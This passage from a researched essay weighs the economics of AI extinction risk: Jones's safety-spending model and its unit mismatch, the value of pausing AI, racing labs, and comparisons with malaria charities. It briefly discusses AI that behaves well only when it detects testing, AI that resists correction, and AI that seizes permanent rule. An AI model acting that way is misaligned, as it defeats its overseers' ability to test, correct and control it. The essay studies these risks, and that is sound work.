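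The draft's shortcut for estimating the best budget mixes units in the same way. Jones starts with the 60%, subtracts 20% to allow for how well spending works, and gets 40% of GDP. But the 60% is a share of one year's GDP, and the 20% is a share of ten years' GDP. If both are expressed as shares of ten years' GDP, the calculation becomes 6% minus 20%, which is negative, so by this shortcut society should spend nothing.

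A January 2025 draft and Jones's August 2025 slides have the same mismatch. Neither Chevalier nor Lashkari mentions it. In the abstract of his published chapter, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most cases. In a January 2026 interview with Stanford's business school, he still gave an average of slightly over 8% (Gilson 2026).

With matching units, the first dollar of safety spending buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, and later dollars buy less. The best budget is zero in every row of the table except the last, where it is about 5% of GDP. In the simulations, zero would be best in roughly 85% of cases instead of 33%, and the average budget would be well under 1%.

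A government has to choose one budget before it knows which simulation resembles the real world, so an average of the best budgets isn't quite what it needs, either. With matching units, the first dollar would return about 52 cents on average across all the simulations, so a government that cared only about people alive today should still spend nothing.

### When a large budget is still right

The mismatch doesn't refute the general argument that a serious risk of extinction justifies heavy spending. Jones chose a 1% risk as a cautious starting point, and many AI researchers would choose a higher figure. If his other main assumptions stay the same, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk is above about 2.4%. The best budget is zero at the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, 8.3% of GDP a year at 5% (the median answer to one question in the survey by Grace and colleagues), and 15.8% at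 10%.

In the original version of the model, almost any risk in the usual range seemed to justify a large budget. With matching units, whether any spending is justified depends on which expert's estimate of the risk is used.

Counting future people can also make the spending worthwhile. Jones's case of modest concern adds one generation the size of today's population and values each newborn's life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. Across the simulations, that would raise the average return on the first dollar from 52 cents to about $2. Most longtermists would give future people far more weight, but even this much goes beyond the purely selfish case that Jones wanted to make.

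In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner use a different method and reach an even larger budget. They compare a world in which AI brings great wealth and a risk of extinction with one in which the wealth is certain but people pay a share of their consumption every year, forever. They find that for a planner who wants to maximise everyone's welfare, the largest share worth paying is at least 10%, even if the risk is about 1%. That figure is for removing the risk completely. A research programme can't do that, so a government choosing one also has to estimate how much of the risk it would remove.

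### What people pay to avoid extinction

Frank doubted that we could use studies of ordinary risks to put a price on a civilization, and Chevalier and Lashkari both question whether extinction is only as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. Many people would say it is worse, but government spending doesn't reflect that view.

Chevalier tests this with asteroids. Like AI, they could kill everyone, and a country that deflects one protects other countries too. She estimates that the United States has halved its risk from asteroids for at most $3 billion. Over ten years, this cuts the chance of losing the whole US population by about 1.2 in 100,000, which prevents about 4,000 expected deaths. The government therefore spent about $750,000 per death averted, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a life ten years from now.

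Her estimate is rough. It includes smaller asteroids that hit the United States and treats each as killing everyone in the country, though most would destroy a city at worst. Without them, spending per death averted rises to about $1.2 million, still far below Jones's figure. She also leaves out the protection that lasts beyond the first ten years, which would lower the spending per death averted.

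If Jones had used $750,000 in his model, the best budget would have been zero even with the mismatched units. But government spending is weak evidence of what citizens want. Only 9% of Americans in a 2023 survey thought NASA shouldn't work on asteroid defence. Chevalier suggests that people may care about extinction but find tiny probabilities hard to judge, which would make it hard for them to press politicians to spend more. This explanation seems more likely than Americans valuing their lives at a tenth of the usual figure when the threat is an asteroid.

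She accepts Jones's main conclusion that society should invest significantly in reducing AI risk, but she questions whether anyone would pay for it. The model treats society as a single person who spends the money and gets all the benefit, so it leaves out the problem Leigh described, that each country has a reason to wait for others to pay. She adds that if America restricted its own AI companies, other countries might take bigger risks to catch up.

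### Nobody has measured what the money buys

The most important number in the model may be the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove. Jones sets it at 50% and tests values from 0% to 99%. He offers no data for it, and it is hard to see where any could come from, since no country has spent a year's income on AI safety.

Jones's rough calculation assumes that spending 1% more lowers the risk by at least 0.01%, which he calls plausible. In his full model, at the recommended budget, spending 1% more lowers the risk by about 0.28%, nearly 30 times that minimum.

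Assumptions about how much risk a given sum would remove differ widely. If GDP means America's $31 trillion, $10 billion lowers the risk in Jones's model by about 0.00011 percentage points. The invented $10 billion programme cuts it by 0.001 points, about nine times as much. Shulman and Thornley assume that $400 billion cuts the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 points, whereas on Jones's curve it would cut the risk of extinction from AI by about 0.0044 points. Shulman and Thornley's package also covers pandemics and nuclear war, so it should do more, but the difference is more than twentyfold, and nobody has measured either figure.

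A more detailed model has the same problem. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, divides an AI company's computing power between customers, safety research and research that makes AI more capable. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, most heavily at the start, cuts the chance of permanently losing control of AI from 75% to 51% in one scenario and from 25% to 14% in another. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service. That would be a small loss for such a large reduction in risk, but Gan notes that the results come from judgments about risk rather than estimated probabilities.

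It isn't obvious what counts as safety spending. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing AI risk would also change how companies develop AI. He put all AI investment at about 1% of US GDP, so a safety budget of 15.8% of GDP would have been about 16 times as large. Safety researchers couldn't use that much money, so most of the cost would have to be income that people gave up because AI arrived later or did less.

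Jones's curve also assumes that safety spending never does harm. In the comments on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post about his paper, one reader worries that spending $100 billion a year could leave the world worse off than spending nothing. People who work on AI risk already accuse one another of increasing it, and a sudden increase in funding might go to those who are. If a programme had a 40% chance of raising the risk by as much as it would otherwise lower it, its expected benefit would fall by 80%.

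### The best budget and the next dollar

How quickly the returns to spending diminish matters as much as the average effect. In Jones's model, the first $10 billion does almost as much good as the second, because both are tiny compared with a year's GDP. In reality, the first money might pay for cheap tests that catch obvious dangers, while later money pays for projects with little chance of success.

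Suppose cheap measures could reduce the risk by up to 0.1 percentage points, each $50 billion spent on them removes half of what remains of those 0.1 points, and no other measures are worth funding. There are 340 million Americans, and Jones values each life at about $6.8 million after accounting for ageing and discounting. Removing the whole 0.1 points would therefore be worth $2.3 trillion.

| Total spent | Risk removed, in points | Average return per dollar | Return on the next dollar |
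|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | — | $32 |
| $50 billion | 0.05 | $23 | $16 |
| $100 billion | 0.075 | $17 | $8 |
| $250 billion | 0.097 | $9 | $1 |
| $1 trillion | 0.1 | $2.30 | Almost nothing |

The best budget in this example is $250 billion, or $25 billion a year for ten years. That is less than 0.1% of GDP and a tiny fraction of what Jones recommends. Yet the first dollar returns $32, compared with 42 cents on his main assumptions with matching units. Reporting only the best budget would make AI safety look much less important here than in Jones's draft, even though the next dollar would do far more good.

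A $1 trillion programme still returns an average of $2.30 per dollar spent, so it passes a cost-benefit test as a whole. But the last $750 billion buys safety worth only about $70 billion.

This bears on the budget Jones now recommends most confidently, a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion a year. In his May 2026 slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, he calls that much spending easy to justify, but notes that his simple calculation ignores how effective the spending is. Over ten years, $100 billion a year would have to cut the risk by about 0.043 percentage points to justify its cost, if only Americans alive today count. On his main curve, it would cut the risk by about 0.011 points. In the example with cheap measures, it would easily justify its cost, though $25 billion a year would achieve nearly as much.

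Ranking problems requires knowing the marginal return on spending, which can't be worked out from the best total budget. At the best budget, the next dollar spent on any problem returns exactly $1, because society should stop spending at that point.

AI safety doesn't rank first even with Jones's original figures. With his mismatched units, the first dollar spent on AI safety returns about $4.20, less than the $5.40 from the hypothetical bed nets. That comparison also favors AI safety, because it values an American life at $10 million and a life saved by nets at $100,000. If the units match, every life is valued at $10 million, and all 8 billion people are counted, the first dollar returns about $10 when spent on AI safety and about $545 when spent on nets.

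For AI safety to match the nets, its first dollars would have to be about 55 times as effective as Jones assumes. In the example with cheap measures, they are about 76 times as effective. Both assumptions are guesses, but the early part of the curve is the part researchers have some chance of studying, by checking what existing grants have produced and which methods work on current systems.

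## Slowing AI down: lost benefits against irreversible harm

Some safety measures require little spending but cause long delays. Suppose a government makes AI companies test each new model for a year before releasing it. The testers' salaries might come to a few hundred million dollars, but everyone would also wait an extra year for whatever benefits the models bring, including faster growth and new medicines. The loss from that delay doesn't appear in any budget, and it can be thousands of times as large as the salaries.

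### Growth bought with a chance of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), Charles Jones asks how large a chance of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In his model, society either adopts advanced AI or does without it forever. Without it, consumption per person grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With it, consumption grows by 10% a year, but adoption carries a one-time risk of immediately killing everyone. Jones values a year of life at six times a year's consumption, based on American figures of about $250,000 and $40,000.

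The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting. In the last two columns, AI also halves the death rate, so people live 200 years on average instead of 100.

| Risk aversion (η) | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth at once | 10% growth, longer lives | Unlimited wealth, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

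The answer falls so sharply because welfare has a ceiling when η is above 1. With η at 2, the welfare from a year of life in Jones's model is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption and today's level is 1. A year of life is therefore worth 6 today and can never be worth more than 7, however rich people become. Ordinary growth would close much of that gap without AI. Added up over the whole future, welfare is 325 without AI and 342 with it, a gain of about 5%, so people should accept about a 5% chance of losing everything. With η at 1 there is no ceiling, and a large enough increase in consumption can justify almost any risk.

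Longer lives aren't subject to the ceiling on how much welfare extra wealth can add, because a second century of life is worth about as much as the first. With η at 2, halving the death rate raises total welfare from 342 to 458 and the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%. Jones says longer lives and extinction are in the same units, since both change how many years people live.

Giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk if AI doesn't lengthen lives and raises it if AI does. With η at 2 and unlimited wealth, cutting the discount rate by about 1.5 percentage points lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lives stay the same length. If the death rate halves, the same cut raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. Birth rates don't change in this model, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and with almost no discounting those extra people outweigh nearly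 everything else. Few longtermists would accept a 91% risk, and it is probably better to distrust the formula. In a simpler version with a fixed number of births a year, Jones finds that doubling lifespans would justify a risk of up to 50%. He also acknowledges that in his model extinction is no worse than the sum of the individual deaths.

Poorer people have more to gain from growth. With η at 2, Jones's formula implies that the average American should accept a 4.9% risk for 10% growth, while someone who consumes a quarter as much should accept a 21% risk, if the growth reached them. A ranking based on American preferences would therefore overstate how much the rest of the world wants AI to slow down.

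### The price of a year's delay

Jones compares adopting AI now with never adopting it. If the risk is below his limit, adopting AI now is better than never adopting it, but adopting it next year might be better still. He acknowledges this, and says it may be best to wait until the risk stops falling before applying his calculation.

His numbers also imply that, with η at 2 and no change in lifespans, delaying 10% growth by a year would reduce welfare about as much as losing 65% of one year's consumption. For the United States, that is about $9 trillion, or 900 times the cost of the hypothetical $10 billion AI programme. If the chance of extinction would otherwise be 1%, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers that chance by at least 0.18 percentage points. If AI would also halve the death rate, the delay must lower the chance by at least 0.64 points.

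A simple count of deaths gives a similar answer. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would halve that number as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would lead to 30 million more deaths, the same as the expected deaths from a 0.38% chance of losing all 8 billion people now alive. This probably overstates the harm from delay, because new treatments need trials and hospitals, and many of the people saved would be old.

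Delay is much easier to justify for someone who gives future generations almost full weight, because a year of lost growth is tiny compared with the whole future, which extinction would end. With Stern's ρ of 0.1%, a stable population and no change in lifespans, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by about 0.01 points.

Tom Houlden's forum post *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds pauses to Jones's simpler model, in which society runs AI for as long as it likes and faces a risk each year. Houlden assumed that AI brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly chance of extinction, and that a six-month pause lowers that chance to 0.95% or 0.9%. In most of the cases he tried, the pause did more harm than good. It helped only when η was low and either the future counted heavily or the pause lowered the risk to 0.9%. But the gains reached 3.3%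 of the value of the future, while he put typical losses at around 0.4%.

Houlden then let society choose the length of the pause, with the risk falling by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. At 10%, a five-year pause would cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause would cut it to 0.27%. A pause was rarely the best choice in his first results, but he later found a coding error that had hidden some cases where it was.

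He also allowed for 2% growth while AI is switched off, which Jones's simpler model leaves out. In one case this cut the best length of time to run the AI from 37 years to 15, and in another the best choice became never to switch it on. The effect was usually modest, because 30% growth with AI is much faster than 2%.

### When people would rather not build it

Growiec and Prettner reach a much stricter conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)*. In their main case, η is 1.5, people discount at 3%, and AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. They find that society should build the technology only if the one-time chance of extinction is below 0.28%. If extinction is eventually certain, it must be at least 196 years away.

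They also consider an AI that shares human goals at first but resists correction if those goals turn out to be wrong. Suppose the chance of immediate extinction is 0.003%, and such an AI would end humanity after 50 years. Society should then accept at most a 1.2% chance that the AI can't be corrected. If the danger instead keeps rising as people get richer, society should never build it.

These limits depend on an assumption about how much life is worth. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of what a person needs to survive, and their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum. Entering consumption in dollars and setting the minimum at $1 a year would give this figure. At that level, people are already so close to the welfare ceiling that even great wealth adds almost nothing. With η at 1.5, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption,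 compared with six in Jones's model.

The next table shows what happens if a year of life is worth six years of consumption and everything else in their main case stays the same.

| Risk aversion (η) | Highest acceptable risk, as published | With Jones's value of life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

With Jones's value, society could also accept certain extinction after about 63 years instead of 196. Higher risk aversion still makes people more cautious, but the claim that a realistic η rules out almost any risk no longer holds. If the maximum acceptable risk is 16%, society would go ahead at either the AI researchers' median estimate of 5% or the superforecasters' 0.38%.

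The economist Henry Thompson thinks such models go too far in assuming that a misaligned AI would destroy humanity. In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, he argues that a powerful AI that wanted resources might gain more by taxing people or trading with them than by killing them, since dead people produce nothing. Rulers have often treated weaker subjects this way. The argument holds only while human output is worth having. Even then, people would live under the permanent rule of a machine, which counts as an AI catastrophe here even if nobody dies.

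### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that a project can pass a cost-benefit test and still be a mistake if people could learn more by waiting. The usual example is a valley that a government could dam now or later but couldn't restore after building the dam.

Suppose an AI system would bring $1 trillion of benefit in each of two periods if it is safe. There is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, in which case releasing it would bring no benefit and cause a permanent loss of $12 trillion. Society can release it now or test it during the first period.

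| Choice | If safe (90%) | If dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | $2 trillion | −$12 trillion | $0.6 trillion |
| Wait, then release only if tests show it is safe | $1 trillion | 0 | $0.9 trillion |
| Wait, learn nothing, then release | $1 trillion | −$12 trillion | −$0.3 trillion |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Releasing the system now has an expected benefit of $1.8 trillion and an expected loss of $1.2 trillion, so its benefit-cost ratio is 1.5. But waiting is better by $0.3 trillion, because the tests let society avoid the loss. If society would learn nothing by waiting, releasing the system now is the best choice.

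The case for delay also requires the harm to be irreversible. If society could switch off a dangerous system after the first period and lose only $1 trillion, releasing it now would be worth $1.7 trillion, and using it would be the cheapest way to find out whether it was safe.

Real tests miss some dangerous systems. In this example, waiting is still the best choice if the tests catch more than three-quarters of them and never flag a safe system as dangerous. The share caught might fall below three-quarters if systems behave well only because they can tell they are being tested.

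Researchers could also use the time to make the system safer. Waiting would be worthwhile if their work cut the chance of danger from 10% to about 3%, even if they never found out whether the original system was dangerous. A pause might bring either benefit, learning or added safety, without the other.

### Permanent damage and sunk investment

Climate economists found that irreversibility can justify either acting early or waiting. Much of the carbon dioxide we emit stays in the air for centuries, so cutting emissions now keeps open the option of a cooler planet. But a government that replaces its coal plants can't get the money back if warming turns out to be mild, which is a reason to wait. Pindyck, among others, pointed out that these two effects work against each other, and which is stronger depends on the numbers.

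The balance is different for AI, because a pause requires little construction and a government can lift it. But some of its costs are irreversible. People may die during the pause from diseases that AI would have cured, and a country that pauses while another takes the lead may never catch up.

Sunk investment can also make it harder to slow down later. A company that has spent $100 billion on data centres loses more from a pause than one that has only drawn up plans. So governments that expect to need a pause have a reason to say so before companies spend the money.

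### How fast to adopt a risky technology

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman of MIT extended this reasoning to a whole economy. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), each sector, such as education or banking, can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have a harmful use, which they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that switched can't switch back. They give the example of schools that come to depend on language models and can't give them up even after it becomes clear that pupils are learning less.

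A sector should switch once

extra output this year > p × s × L

Here p is the chance that the disaster strikes this year, s is the chance that the sector would then be stuck, and L is the discounted value of everything it would lose by being stuck forever. Each year without a disaster lowers p, because people become more confident that the danger isn't real. The new technology's advantage over the old one also grows, so every sector eventually switches.

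Their example assumes a 20% chance that the danger is real. If it is, the disaster comes after 20 years on average, and half the sectors that have switched are stuck with the new technology. Each stuck sector then suffers damage worth one to five times its output every year. The old technology grows by 2% a year, and people discount the future at 4% a year. The next table, calculated from their formula, shows the share of sectors that should have switched by each date.

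| Years from now | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | Under 1% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | All | 58% |
| 60 | All | All |

Adoption starts slowly and then speeds up. After the first two decades, it is also slower for a technology that improves faster. Acemoglu and Lensman explain that such a technology does more damage when people misuse it, so being stuck with it is worse. A short delay also loses little of the benefit, because most of it comes much later.

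That result is sensitive to the discount rate. At the 4% rate, damage that starts at $1 a year and grows with the technology has a present value of $71 if growth is 2.6%, but $500 if growth is 3.8%, because 3.8% is so close to 4%. The paradox disappears at a discount rate of 5%, where all sectors should switch within about 32 years for the faster technology and 36 years for the slower one.

The case for going slowly depends more on whether the harm is irreversible. If only 1 in 20 sectors would be stuck with the new technology, instead of half, and the discount rate is still 4%, every sector should switch to it within about 24 years instead of almost 60. If none would be stuck, they should all switch as soon as the new technology is better. A government could therefore speed up safe adoption by making sure hospitals, banks and schools can still work without AI.

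Without regulation, companies will adopt the new technology too early because they bear only part of any damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order, since a social media company could profit from spreading false information that would be ruinous for a democracy. A tax on using the technology can correct both problems if each sector has its own rate. Where that is impractical, governments can help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

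The model leaves out extinction and risk aversion. It also assumes that people learn about the technology's danger as time passes, however little they use it. If people instead learn mainly by using it, they will learn little while it is kept out of every sector. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that it might then be better to try it in a few sectors first.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both from use and from waiting. Using a technology more widely reveals its effects but can't be undone, while waiting is safe but postpones the benefits. They recommend a limit on how far a company may scale up in each period, which the regulator changes as evidence comes in. They prove that this rule gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know how much the company has learned or how badly its interests differ from the public's. Of the rules that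 give this guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. A company that learns of a danger can still go slower than the limit.

The proof assumes that the company wants to slow down when the news is bad enough, and that people can discover the danger gradually. If the first clear sign of danger is the catastrophe itself, a speed limit still gives safety researchers more time, but a regulator can't rely on evidence to know when to tighten the limit.

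### The case for hurrying

Slowing down has another drawback if the world is already dangerous. In *Existential risk and growth* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell argue that nuclear weapons and engineered viruses pose some risk every year, so halting progress wouldn't make people safe. They give two reasons why faster progress can lower the total risk. Humanity spends less time at each dangerous level of technology, and people become willing to give up more consumption for safety as they grow richer. Risk then rises at first and later falls, and faster growth makes the safe period come sooner.

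The December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, whose abstract is quoted in Marginal Revolution's post of the same name (2025), concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". But the paper distinguishes the risk of living with existing technology from the risk of trying something new. If each new experiment carries a fixed risk, running it sooner doesn't change the total. If hurrying makes the experiments more dangerous, faster growth raises the risk from experiments, according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026).

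Suppose humanity needs 50 years at today's speed of technological progress to get through a dangerous period. In one scenario, existing technology brings a 0.2% chance of extinction each year and new experiments bring 0.02%. In the other, existing technology brings 0.02% and new experiments bring 0.2%. In both, the yearly risk from experiments rises with the square of the speed of progress.

| Speed of progress | Total risk if existing technology is the main danger | Total risk if new experiments are the main danger |
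|---|---|---|
| A third of today's | 26% | 6% |
| Today's | 10% | 10% |
| Three times today's | 6% | 26% |

The same reasoning can therefore support tripling the speed of progress or cutting it to a third. It is a good argument against stopping forever, because the existing dangers would then never end, but a weaker one against a pause of a few years.

For AI, new experiments look like the larger danger. Ord estimates a 10% existential risk from AI over the next century and about 7% from all other dangers, or roughly 0.07 percentage points a year. Even if advanced AI would remove all those other dangers the day it arrived, a year's delay would add only about 0.07 points of risk. On this count, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from AI by more than that. In Jones's model, the growth and medicine lost to delay are a larger loss than this added risk.

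The argument that richer societies buy more safety also assumes somebody chooses policy well. In a 2019 discussion of an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objected that countries, however rich, build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest. Aschenbrenner and Trammell accept that bad enough policy can reverse their result. Aschenbrenner had also warned in a 2020 draft, *Existential Risk and Growth*, that catastrophe might be unavoidable if growth raises risk strongly and returns to safety research diminish quickly.

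### When rivals don't wait

Waiting is valuable only to someone who can make everyone wait. David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026) shows how a race can destroy that value. Suppose two companies are about to release similar systems, each with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that would harm both companies. The first to release its system safely wins $100 billion, and the other gets nothing. A company that goes first can expect to win $90 billion on average. If it waits, its rival goes first, and it faces the same 10% risk of catastrophe with no chance of the prize. Going first is therefore worth $90 billion more than waiting, however bad the catastrophe would be.

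This holds only if the rival is certain to go ahead and is no more careful. If one company's restraint makes the other more likely to hold back, the size of the catastrophe matters again. Tan cites earlier work which found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe is greater than the advantage of winning. He suggests making companies liable for unsafe releases and sharing the prize, so that they lose less by coming second.

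The value of a pause therefore depends on who joins it. If a pause by every country would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, a pause by one country might cut it by only 0.25 points if half of the dangerous work continues abroad. The pausing country still bears its full share of the delay. In Jones's model with η at 2 and a 1% risk, a 0.25-point cut would be just enough to justify a year's delay if AI brings only growth, and not nearly enough if it also halves the death rate.

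### What the benefit-cost ratio leaves out

An ordinary benefit-cost ratio compares a project with doing nothing. When waiting is possible, going ahead now gives up the chance to decide later, so an analyst also has to count the value of that chance as a cost. In the two-period example, it is worth $0.9 trillion. Adding it to the expected loss of $1.2 trillion lowers the ratio for immediate release from 1.5 to 0.86. Because the ratio is now below 1, immediate release fails the test.

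An analyst can avoid the problem by treating "release now", "release after a year of testing" and "never release" as separate projects and choosing the one with the highest net benefit. Ranking them by the ratio of benefits to costs would be misleading, because a short delay with a small benefit could score higher than a longer one that does much more good. The analyst should also count any delay a safety measure causes as a cost of that measure, even if no government pays for it.

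If waiting would teach us nothing and make nothing safer, being able to decide later has no value, and the ordinary benefit-cost ratio is correct. A pause without any safety research might teach us little and make little safer. Research without a pause might also achieve little if its results came too late to use. An analyst who scored the pause and the research separately could therefore reject both, even if their combined benefits exceeded their combined costs.

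## Charity rankings: AI safety compared with malaria nets

Donors already choose between AI safety and malaria nets, and their test is much harder to pass than a government's. A safety rule in a rich country can pass if it costs less than about $10 million per life saved, which is close to the value Jones used. GiveWell (2026), which looks for the most cost-effective charities, directed $427 million to aid programmes in 2025 and estimates that this money will save 86,000 lives, at about $5,000 each. Critics of Jones's paper have pointed out that money that only just passes his test could save 2,000 times as many people through charities like these.

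### What it costs to save a life

A bed net costs about $6, but most children who sleep under one would have survived without it, so saving a life takes many nets. For grants from 2022 to 2024, GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* puts the average cost of saving a life at $5,500 for nets, $4,500 for cash that encourages parents to vaccinate their babies, $4,000 for malaria medicine and $3,500 for vitamin A. The invented nets in earlier sections cost $16,700 per life saved, about three times as much as real ones.

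These figures combine trial results with local death rates. In one example from GiveWell's *Are our Top Charities saving the same lives each year?*, preventive medicine halves a yearly malaria death rate of 0.5% among children. Treating a child for a year therefore has a 0.25% chance of saving the child's life. At about $7 per child, that comes to $2,800 per life saved.

### What an AI programme has to match

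At $5,000 a life, $10 billion spent on malaria nets saves 2 million people. To match that, a $10 billion AI safety programme has to cut the chance of an event that kills 5 billion people by 2 million / 5 billion, or 0.04 percentage points. That is about 26 times the cut needed to pass Shulman and Thornley's cautious version of the US rules. So AI safety could easily be worth funding for the US government and still do far less good per dollar than nets.

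| What the programme prevents | Cut needed, counting lives | Cut needed, counting years of life |
|---|---|---|
| An event that kills 5 billion people | 0.04 points | 0.074 points |
| Extinction | 0.025 points | 0.046 points |

The last column is higher because malaria mostly kills children under five. That column assumes that a child saved today lives another 60 years, while the average person alive has about 32.5 years left.

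To match the nets, the hypothetical $10 billion programme would have to remove about 0.8% of the extinction risk from AI if that risk is 3%, as the specialists in the forecasting tournament estimated. At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, it would have to remove 6.6%. If the programme cuts the chance of extinction by 0.001 percentage points, it spends $125,000 for each expected death it averts, which is 25 times GiveWell's figure.

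No donor could spend $10 billion on nets this year at $5,000 a life, though, because that would mean saving 2 million lives. Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, and $10 billion is 23 times what GiveWell directed in 2025, according to Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*. Reid accepts that each extra dollar achieves less as funding grows. If the average cost over the $10 billion rose to $10,000 a life, the AI programme would need to cut the chance of extinction by only 0.0125 percentage points to match the nets.

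A smaller grant avoids this problem. $1 million spent on malaria nets saves about 200 people at the current price, so a $1 million AI grant has to cut the chance of extinction by 1 in 40 million to match it.

### If future people count

Extinction would also prevent all later births. Suppose each later century would have 8 billion people, and humanity has the same chance r of dying out in each. If humanity survives AI, it can expect to last 1/r centuries, counting this one.

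| Chance of extinction in each later century | Lives at stake | Cut needed to match the nets |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 billion | 0.0025 points |
| 1% | 800 billion | 0.00025 points |
| 0.1% | 8 trillion | 0.000025 points |

The invented programme does worse than the nets in the first row, but four times as well as them in the second and 40 times as well in the third.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that calculations like this tend to depend on an unstated assumption that the danger will soon pass. Suppose the extinction risk r is the same in every century, including this one, and a programme removes a share f of this century's risk. The programme lowers the chance of extinction this century by f × r, and survival is worth 1/r centuries, so the benefit is f × r × 1/r = f centuries. Halving the risk is therefore worth half a century of human life, whether the risk is 1% or 20%. That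 is a large benefit, but far less than trillions of lives. Reaching trillions requires a reason to think humanity would be much safer after this century. One possible reason is that people only have to solve the problem of controlling AI once, but the ranking would then depend mostly on that claim.

Thorstad also questions the very large populations assumed in some of these calculations, since people tend to have fewer children as they get richer. If each later century had 1 billion people instead of 8 billion, the cut needed in the 1% row would rise to about 0.002 points, and the invented programme would again rank below the nets.

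Adding future people only to the AI side also leaves out any descendants of the children saved from malaria. If every child saved meant one extra person in each later century, the benefit of the nets would grow by the same factor as the loss from extinction, and the cut needed would return to 0.025 points. Longtermists can reply that the extra population fades, because parents who lose a child often have another and because later populations depend on many other things. They are probably right, but the AI programme's advantage depends on the extra population fading.

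### How 80,000 Hours ranks problems

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, ranks problems by their scale, how neglected they are and how solvable they are. In an earlier version of its method, described in *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world’s problems*, solvability means the share of a problem that people would solve by doubling the resources they spend on it. An analyst can multiply the three factors to estimate the good that an extra dollar does:

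(good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

The first factor is scale, the second is solvability and the third is neglectedness. The percentages cancel, which leaves good done per dollar.

To apply this to AI safety, an analyst needs to know how much people already spend on it. The funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin* gave about $550 million in 2025, and the bulletin's estimates for 2026 add up to about $1.8 billion. Both totals are rough, count some grants twice, and leave out spending by governments and by AI companies' own safety teams.

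Suppose AI has a 1% chance of ending humanity, which means 80 million expected deaths. If doubling the $1.8 billion spent on AI safety removed 1% of that risk, it would avert 800,000 deaths at $2,250 each, less than malaria nets cost per death averted. If it removed only 0.1% of the risk, each death averted would cost $22,500, far more than with nets. The two would cost the same, $5,000 per death averted, if the extra spending removed 0.45% of the risk.

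AI safety is also less neglected than it was. Shulman and Thornley estimated that the world spent under $100 million a year on it. If doubling the budget still removes the same share of the risk, an extra dollar now does about one-eighteenth as much good as it did then. Spending on AI safety remains small compared with spending on climate change, which is about $1.6 trillion a year according to 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*.

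80,000 Hours has put AI at the top of its list since 2016. Its scores that year implied that work on AI risk was over 1,000 times as promising as work on health in developing countries, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*. In June 2025 it merged its separate categories into something closer to a single ranking and added more AI problems, as explained in its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025). The 2026 list starts with AI systems that seek power, people who use AI to seize power, and pandemics, in that order. Preventable diseases such as malaria are near the bottom, just above climate change.

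80,000 Hours acknowledges how much this order depends on its values. If future generations didn't matter, powerful AI weren't coming soon and donors preferred safer bets, AI would stand out less. If animals didn't matter either, global health might come first. But if AI transforms the world by 2030, AI and pandemics could plausibly stay at the top even for someone who cares only about people alive today.

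The list has weaknesses as a guide for donors. 80,000 Hours stopped actively investigating problems unrelated to advanced AI in April 2025, so its view of malaria will increasingly rest on old research. It also takes advice from people who share its values. The forum post *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank* discusses this in its call for more openness. Outsiders can't easily recalculate the list's order, whereas they can recalculate GiveWell's cost per life.

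The list also ranks problems for people choosing a career, and an extra person can be worth much more than an extra dollar. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* explains that when Coefficient Giving hires one fewer person to assess grants, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. If staff are this scarce, a small donor who adds to the unspent money may achieve very little, while someone who takes the job may achieve a lot. AI could therefore deserve to rank first for careers but lower for donations.

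### Separate budgets for separate worldviews

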